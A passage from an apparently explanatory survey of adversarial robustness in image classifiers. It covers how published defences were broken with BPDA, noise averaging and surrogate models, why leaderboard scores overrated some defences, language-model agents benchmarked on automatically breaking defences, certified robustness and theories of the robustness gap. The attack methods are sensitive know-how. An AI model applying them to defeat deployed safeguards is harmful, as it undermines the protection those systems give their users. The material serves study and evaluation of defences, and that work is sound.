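Copying the classifier's scores for an ordinary image of another class always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attack images. A much slower version of the detector, which combined ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the attack's objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector wrongly rejects ordinary images. Hosseini and colleagues independently published a very similar attack in 2019. The attack might fail against an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are much harder to copy,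 but Tramèr and colleagues left that question open.

### Carlini's verdict

Before the 2020 study, Carlini expected to find that defences had undeniably improved, but he wrote afterwards that they were "failing in just the same way as before" (Carlini, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, 2020). Ten of the thirteen papers had at least tried an adaptive attack, which he counted as real progress. But many of the defences again made gradients hard to follow, even though their developers had argued at length that they did not.

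One of the thirteen defences put every score through an exponential and then a logarithm. The two cancel out mathematically, but a computer's rounding makes their gradient unstable, and removing them broke the defence. Another defence combined three networks, four scoring terms and a lot of randomness. Its inventors had raised the perturbation budget to 25/255 on CIFAR-10 and accuracy still stayed above 0%, which they should have recognised as a sign that their attacks were weak. On handwritten digits, trying a few thousand random changes per image was enough to bring its accuracy below 50%.

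Carlini's verdict applies less well to the noise detector. Its gradients were usable, but the attacks in the original paper were optimised for a goal that would not evade the detector even if fully achieved. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a separate and deeper problem than bad gradients. But the mistake was not new, because the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had also relied on peculiarities of particular attacks.

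None of the thirteen breaks needed a new technique. BPDA, EOT and attacks without gradients were all already in the literature, so better tools alone would not have solved the problem. Carlini blames the difficulty of evaluating defences, a shortage of qualified reviewers, and poor incentives. Each of the three conferences was receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers at a time. A researcher who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

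### Defences on the leaderboard that AutoAttack overrated

The same pattern appears among the few RobustBench entries whose AutoAttack and best-known scores differ widely. MeanSparse, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), is an addition to a network that has already been through adversarial training. For each channel of internal signals, it computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images. It then replaces any value $a$ close to the mean with the mean itself:

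$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. Their operator therefore gives a constant output within a band around the mean, which makes the gradient there zero. Most values lie near the mean, so the network could hardly have learned through the operator, and they added it only after training. The zero gradient also hinders PGD, but BPDA avoids the problem.

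In 2021 another group inserted a neural-ODE block into a WideResNet-70-16. The block processes the network's signals by solving a differential equation, which its inventors designed so that small disturbances would die out. In this case, testers made adversarial examples for the original network without the block, and many of them also fooled the network with it. The table shows robust accuracies in percent from RobustBench:

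| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the WideResNet-94-16 of 2024 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse on the RaWideResNet-70-16 of 2023 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| Neural-ODE block on a WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |
| k-winners-take-all in a DenseNet-121 | 18.50 | 7.40 | – |

Wherever the table allows a comparison, the added defence appeared to gain between 1 and 5 points but ended up below the network it was meant to improve. If the organizers had relied on AutoAttack alone, the neural-ODE network would have held the CIFAR-10 record from 2021 until April 2024. The network in the last row is different from the one Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Testers reduced its accuracy to 7.40% with one run of PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

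The leaderboard marks the AutoAttack scores of the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all networks as potentially unreliable, but not those of MeanSparse. The leaderboard's automatic warning depends on Square Attack doing better than the gradient-based attacks, and an operator that disrupts only some of the gradients may not trigger it. A tester therefore had to know how MeanSparse worked to recognise that its scores might be unreliable.

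An adaptive attack doesn't always lower a defence's measured accuracy by much. MixedNUTS, which blends a robust network with an ordinary one to raise clean accuracy, scores 70.08% under AutoAttack. Its developers adapted the attack to their defence and reported 69.71%, which is still the lowest figure on the leaderboard for that network.

### Purification and other test-time defences

Some defences that RobustBench excludes adjust the image or the network at test time, so an attacker faces a slightly different classifier each time. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), Croce, Gowal and colleagues broke nine such defences in a single 2022 study.

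The most active line of this work is purification, which tries to remove the attacker's change from an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. With a diffusion model, the defender adds enough noise to mask the change, and the model then removes the noise over many steps. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the defence isn't tied to one kind of budget. But the random noise and the long chain of steps cause the stochastic and vanishing gradients that misled testers in 2018. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) notes that attacks designed with knowledge of diffusion purification have lowered its reported robustness.

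The same paper measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker against two simpler clean-up methods, using web-shop pages that an AI agent reads as images. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Attackers who used BPDA and averaged over the noise reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only about 60 pages, and the figures are uncertain by several points either way, but the drops are much larger than that.

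Researchers continue to propose purifiers. The one in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the image, then rebuilds it step by step from a compressed description, and is designed to avoid restoring the attacker's change. Lin and colleagues report an average robust accuracy 26 points above adversarial training across several kinds of budget. Adversarial training does poorly in this comparison because it prepares a network mainly for the budget used in training. They also argue that their method is harder to attack because it has no trained weights, but BPDA defeats JPEG compression, which has no trained weights either.

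### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that didn't need adversarial training. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, with noise added to each. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each produce a set of scores, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and 48% on CIFAR-100, more than five points above the best earlier score.

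CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from all of that class's values. Finally it takes the $k$-th highest value for each class. The following example has three layers and $k=2$, and an attacker has fooled the second layer completely:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 scores | 5 | 3 | 0 |
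| Layer 2 scores | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Layer 3 scores | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain average | 4.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Averaging gives "dog" because of one extreme score, while CrossMax still gives "cat", so CrossMax resists a single fooled layer. But the dog's score of −2 depends only on layer 1, where "dog" is 2 points behind "cat", and the cat's score of 0 does not respond to small changes. An attacker who follows the gradient of the cat's lead over the dog therefore gets no information from layers 2 and 3, so most of the network is hidden from the attack.

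Fort and Lakshminarayanan were also confident because cat-like features appeared when they changed a blank image without limit to raise its score for "cat". Robust networks often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it on 100 test images at 8/255. They made the attack stronger in stages, with these results in percent:

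| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| … made for a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| … and averaged over the defence's noise (EOT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| … with a different loss and more steps and samples | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Replacing CrossMax with an average did the most damage on CIFAR-10. The attacker used the average only to create the images and tested them on the real defence. Standard AutoAttack had overstated the robust accuracy by about 50 points. The cat-like features were real, but they were poor evidence of robustness. Robust networks tend to have interpretable gradients, but networks that are not robust can have them too, as ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences of 2020, had already shown.

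The attackers also made a mistake, which Fort found. Their first version ran several attacks in a row and measured each budget from the previous attack's result instead of the original image, so some changes were ten times too large. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but only in the version with public code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported somewhat higher scores for larger, unreleased networks, some of them adversarially trained.

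### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can devise such attacks without help. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched about 600,000 papers and found 211 that proposed distinct defences and came with code. After a few hours on each, they could run the code of only 46. Most of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

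The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and the benchmark adds 24 from a self-study course whose code is deliberately short and clear. An agent (a language model that can run programs and read the results) receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. It succeeds if it brings accuracy below half the defence's accuracy on clean images. This standard is lenient, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a success does not prove a defence worthless, since they may not have reproduced it at its best.

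In their first tests, in March 2025, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the real defences. A purpose-built agent, which worked through four stages in order, did better. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, it got this far on the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through it | 22 |
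| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Most of the failures came before any attack began, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. These are software engineering problems. But when obfuscated gradients stopped the agent's attack from making progress, the agent never found the remedy, and Tramèr and colleagues thought that finding it was the part of the job that needed judgement. Giving the agent the published attack on the defence did not help much.

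The version of the paper that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML a few months later has higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. In March 2026, the benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes an automated research agent that discovered better attacks than the best published ones, and recommends testing new defences against such agents at a minimum.

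### What a failed attack proves

A single adversarial example disproves a claim that a classifier is robust on that image, and anyone can check the example by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier on it. Zhang and colleagues did this after an error of their own, saving the attacked images to disk and testing them with a separate program. A small circle of researchers, with Carlini in most of the groups, broke many of the defences, but this matters little because others can verify their results without trusting them.

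Failed attacks can be evidence that a classifier is robust, though they can't prove it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the attack was to find an adversarial example if one existed. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate this likelihood by retraining the classifier's last layer so that an adversarial example is certain to exist near every image, then running the original attack again. The attack used to support Ensemble Everything Everywhere found these examples only 60% of the time.

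Suppose that rate carried over to the real classifier, and that someone thought an image equally likely to be robust or not. After one failed attack, the probability that it is robust would be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times (1-0.6)} \approx 71\%.$$

A second attack of the same kind would add very little evidence, because it would probably go wrong for the same reason as the first. Independent attacks by people who understand the defence are more informative. Researchers have made such attacks on adversarial training for years, and different methods give almost the same robust accuracy for its best-known network. No other defence without a proof has a comparable record, and Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

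Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, still describe progress on small perturbations as slow after a decade, and often held back by poor evaluations. All four have worked on breaking defences, which may influence their view of the field, though the leaderboard's history gives that view some support.

### Certified robustness and its cost

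Certified robustness relies on proof instead of failed attacks. One method of proof sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one signal lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range, no permitted change to the image can alter the classification. But the simplest version of the method ignores how signals depend on one another. For example, it gives the first signal minus itself a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although the result is always zero. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the network usually needs special training to keep the ranges narrow.

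RobustBench lists one network with a proven robust accuracy, a five-layer network from 2020. It is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so 40 of the 10,000 images remain in doubt. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%. The best adversarially trained network of that year with the same training images had 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% accuracy under attack. It was also far larger, so the difference isn't due to the proof alone.

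Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size, because the proof doesn't look inside it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard guarantee in 2019. The defender takes an ordinary classifier $f$, usually trained on noisy images, and builds a new classifier $g$. For each image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies and returns the answer that $f$ gives most often. If $f$ gives that answer with probability $p > 1/2$, then

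$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. It is 1.28 when $p$ is 90% and 2.33 when $p$ is 99%.

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. A share $p$ of the cloud lies in the region where $f$ gives the winning answer, and the attacker's change shifts the cloud. The shift does the most harm if that region ends at a flat boundary directly across its path. Because the region contains a share $p$ of the cloud, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. After a shift of length $d$, the share still inside is

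$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until $d$ reaches the distance to the boundary. A real network's region may have a much more complicated shape, but a result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that none can do worse than the flat one.

The defender has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies the same way, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this certifies a Euclidean distance of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies increases the distance only to 0.95. Classifying one image this way takes a thousand or more forward passes, while an adversarially trained network needs one.

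The guarantee also fits the standard CIFAR-10 test badly. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, so the certificate has to reach that far. The noise level determines how consistently the noisy copies must receive the same answer:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Typical change in brightness steps | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
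| 0.25 | 64 | all but about 2 in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 128 | 99.975% |
| 1.0 | 255 | 95.9% |

No defender can sample enough noisy copies to establish the first figure. The last is easy to check, but it requires noise as large as the whole brightness range, which leaves very little of a 32-by-32 photograph intact. The defender therefore gives up either the certificate or much of the clean accuracy. Smoothing works better against small Euclidean budgets, which need only moderate noise. For deployed systems that handle both images and text, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that satisfactorily combines provable guarantees with scalability and practical robustness.

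A certificate applies only to changes within its stated budget. No attack can cause an error that a valid proof rules out, so an attacker has to use changes outside that budget, some of which may be just as hard for a person to notice. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences.

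## Why robust accuracy is harder to raise than ordinary accuracy

The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, while the best classifier on RobustBench labels 73.7% correctly under attack. Adversarial training works, but it has improved slowly. Most explanations concern the number of training images, the patterns that networks learn from them, a conflict between robust and ordinary accuracy, or the size of the network. Researchers also spent much of their time on broken defences, but that doesn't explain why adversarial training itself has improved so slowly.

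### Too few training images

Adversarial training can make a classifier robust on its training images but much less robust on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack. On the test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

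To find out whether a better training method could close such a gap, they studied an artificial problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown list whose entries have a typical size of 1, $z$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ is about $d^{1/4}$. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions $\sigma$ is about 7, so each single number is mostly noise.

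One training example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses $w = yx$ as an estimate of $\theta$ and classifies a new example by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. The noise in the 3,072 products largely cancels, while the contributions of $\theta$ add up. But an attacker's small shifts also add up, lowering the sum by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, as Goodfellow and colleagues had shown for linear classifiers. Because $w$ is mostly noise, its entries are about seven times too large, which strengthens the attack by the same factor. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in $w$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks to the size of $\theta$ when $n$ reaches about $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d}$.

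Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than this averaging. For attacks above a minimum size and up to $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the number of examples needed for robust learning satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55, and 55 times the 50,000 training images would be 2.8 million. This is not a forecast, because the constants $c$ and $c'$ are unknown, and with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ the factor $\varepsilon^2$ alone reduces 55 to about 3.5. The model also assumes that the data form Gaussian clouds around two points, which photographs do not. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may contain much less noise than their model, and that a method with built-in knowledge of images could need fewer training images.

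They also described a case in which robustness requires no extra data. If every number in an example is either +1 or −1, rounding to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. On MNIST, whose digits are almost purely black and white, adding a layer that does this kind of rounding greatly reduced the number of images a robust network needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

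If data is the bottleneck, extra images should help robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found this pattern on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy. The extra photographs of October 2020 also helped robust accuracy more, raising it by nearly nine points on CIFAR-10 while clean accuracy rose by six. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proved that about $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples can fill the gap in the Gaussian model, which is consistent with the success of unlabelled photographs in 2019.

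Generated images fit the explanation less well. The generators learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so their output can't contain any information about the world beyond what those photographs and the generator's design provide. Yet generated images helped raise robust accuracy from 57% to more than 70%. The original photographs must therefore have contained enough information to train a much better classifier than adversarial training had produced from them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalize well, and stresses the amount of training data.

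### Patterns that an attacker can alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are easy to fool because they learn real patterns that happen to be fragile. They call any number computed from an image a feature $f$, for example a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

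$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training teaches a network to use such features because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether or not people can see it.

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist in CIFAR-10:

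1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and run PGD until the network gives the image that class. The budget is a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 2 brightness steps per value if spread evenly.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture of a dog may now have the label "frog", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, in the ordinary way.
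5. Test the new network on the original test images with their correct labels.

In one version the target class was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images in percent:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
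| Altered images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score about 10%. With random targets, the attack may have shifted some visible features slightly towards the new label, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. This shift can't explain the last row, where every training picture of a dog is labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible dog would answer "frog" for every dog in the test set. The training images labelled "dog" are all altered pictures of deer. To answer "dog" for a real dog, the network must have learned from the small changes that PGD made to those pictures, and the changes must resemble something in real photographs of dogs.

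In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at the same Euclidean budget. That robust accuracy was higher than the 0.0% from ordinary training on the original images, but less than a third of the 70.9% from adversarial training.

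The explanation accounts for why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar images will learn similar fragile features. Among five architectures trained on the relabelled images, those that learned most from them were also the easiest to fool with another network's adversarial examples. The explanation also helps explain the shortage of data, because adversarial training has to discard every signal that an attacker can reverse, so the network learns less from each image.

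Not all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could not learn the target class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. The relabelling experiment is also weak evidence about the errors that remain after adversarial training, because when Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with an adversarially trained network, new networks trained on them did poorly on the original test set.

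### Features that interfere with one another

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with $m$ outputs has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

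$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

When the directions a classifier uses to represent features overlap, its reading of one feature includes interference from the others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that this interference stays small on natural images because only a few features are active at a time, but that an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05. An image that activates three of them at strength 1 adds 0.15 to the cat reading. An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as a fully active cat feature.

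If superposition causes adversarial examples, the features that the attacker changes need not predict the label, whereas Ilyas and colleagues argue that they do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor", so fragile but predictive features may also contribute.

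The clearest case of crowding is an ImageNet network that computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so any interference would have to be among features inside the network. If crowding were the main problem, wider networks should be much more robust. Larger networks did gain about three points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they had enough images, but they were deeper as well as wider, so the gain does not test this idea.

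### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p, \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

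Suppose an image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and $d$ independent weak features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean only $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ on the correct side of zero. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the mean of their average is three standard deviations on the correct side, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. With 3,072 weak features, $\eta$ is only 0.054. An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$, or 0.11, can move the mean of the average three standard deviations to the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. The strong feature would need a change of more than 1 to switch sides, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

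Combining the features cleverly doesn't help. Take an example whose strong feature is correct, and let the attacker reverse its weak features. It now looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such examples make up 5% of the data, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has to get at least four fifths of them right. Each correct answer there is a wrong answer on the attacked twin. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

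$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is $19\delta$ when $p$ is 0.95:

| Clean accuracy (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 99 | 19 |
| 98 | 38 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 95 | 95 |

Researchers dispute whether photographs behave like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels all of them correctly and withstands every change up to $r$, simply by giving each input the label of the nearest class. People seem to do something similar, since they recognize attacked images easily. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. The proof also doesn't show how to find such a classifier from 50,000 images.

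Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give a more precise version of the optimistic case. They prove that, for two classes, the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier lies close to the boundary of the best classifier under attack. The distance between them is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or to $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is smooth. They describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that the data have continuous densities, while the example used by Tsipras and colleagues includes a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1.

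Their guarantee is also of little practical use for images. It concerns the position of the boundary, and a small shift can still cause many errors if many images lie near the boundary. For a finite training set, the guarantee requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $d = 3072$, that is more than $10^{6900}$ images.

Bunzel matched 184 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100. Only two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

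Clean accuracy drops much less in the models at the top of the CIFAR-10 table. The record holder's clean accuracy is 93.7%, and the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained reached 95.8%, while Bunzel lists ordinary WideResNets at 95% to 96%. This comparison favors the robust networks, which trained on millions of generated images. Still, clean and robust accuracy rose together for years, which could not have happened if every gain in one required a fixed loss in the other.

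Adversarial training seems to lose some clean accuracy without gaining any robustness in return. *Robust Alignment* identified the training images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but got wrong under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training attack to that tenth on just these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy, while weakening it on the other images did serious damage. The method based on this finding improved both accuracies over earlier methods, as did Wang and Liu's 2025 method. Both groups used networks much smaller than the record holder, so their results are better evidence that standard adversarial training loses clean accuracy unnecessarily than that the loss could be eliminated.

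### Networks that are too small

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on network size. To fit the labels of $n$ training images, a network needs roughly $n$ weights. To fit them smoothly, it needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a network with $p$ weights, leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits the labels, the law is

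$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function have nearly the same value almost everywhere. A given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches random labels on all $n$ images with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for the network to be likely to contain one that fits the labels.

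The law needs three assumptions. First, the network's weights must not be astronomically large, and its output must change smoothly as the weights change. Second, the images must come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Third, the labels must be partly random, and the network must fit them closely enough to memorize some of the randomness. If training stops before that point, the bound may not apply. Bubeck and Sellke noted this and cited the early stopping of Rice and colleagues as a practical example.

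For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The WideResNet-70-16 has more weights than that, but when trained on only the original images it did barely better than a much smaller network, so exceeding $nd$ was not sufficient. The number of weights needed is uncertain, because images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke expect a smaller "effective dimension" to apply in place of $d$.

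Bubeck and Sellke applied their law of robustness to MNIST in what they called a "highly speculative" comparison. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion weights, while robust networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. But the law concerns Euclidean changes and the fit to the training images, while the benchmarks measure accuracy under l-infinity attacks on new images.

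Das and colleagues later generalized the law to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption and found that about $n$ weights, rather than $nd$, may then be enough. For CIFAR-10 that would be about 50,000 weights, and every network on the leaderboard has many times more.

### Absolute limits and high prices

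A few theoretical results would rule out a robust classifier. In 2018 Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi showed that for some distributions, every boundary between classes passes close to most examples. No amount of data or computing would help in that case. But Schmidt and colleagues object that the same bounds apply to human vision, and people classify most adversarial examples correctly. Ilyas and colleagues add that such barriers can't fully explain what happens in practice, since adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks.

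The limit in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed example also applies to every method, but it restricts the combination of clean and robust accuracy. A classifier in that example can reach 95% on both, far above the CIFAR-10 record of 74% for robust accuracy. If photographs resembled the example, a robust classifier could not gain the last few points of clean accuracy, but 74% robust accuracy would still be a poor result.

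The Gaussian model sets a limit only for a fixed number of examples and a learner without prior knowledge, so more images or a network design better suited to images would overcome it. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, robustness requires more weights. If interference is the cause, giving the network more capacity for features should help too. None of these explanations rules out higher robust accuracy, but the amount of data and the network size needed may be very large. Fitted scaling laws are a better guide to those amounts than any of the proofs.

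A classifier that gives up fragile features needs more training data because it has to learn the class from the features that remain. Giving them up sets an absolute limit on accuracy only for images whose remaining features no longer identify the class, including images that an attack changes so much that their original label no longer applies.

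## How much compute it would take to close the gap

Debenedetti and colleagues published scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues did so in 2024. One author, Bhavya Kailkhura, worked on both papers. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a classifier's performance from the size of the network, the amount of data and the compute. Both groups concluded that compute alone would not close the gap. Raising robust accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about five million times the compute by the 2023 formula, but about a hundred times by the 2024 one.

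### The 320-model study

Debenedetti and colleagues chose six ingredients of adversarial training and varied each of them:

| Ingredient | Options |
|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 or 70-16 |
| Function applied to each layer's outputs | ReLU or the smoother GELU |
| Loss | the original one of Mądry and colleagues, or TRADES |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 |
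| Length of training | 100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging |
| Generated images | none or one million |

The options multiply to 320, which is the number of classifiers they trained, using more than ten thousand GPU hours.

A much simpler model, made of 50 small decision trees, was used to find which settings mattered. It predicts a classifier's AutoAttack score from its settings alone. After being fitted to 70% of the classifiers, it closely predicted the scores of the other 30%. Its predictions relied most on generated images, the loss function and the number of weights.

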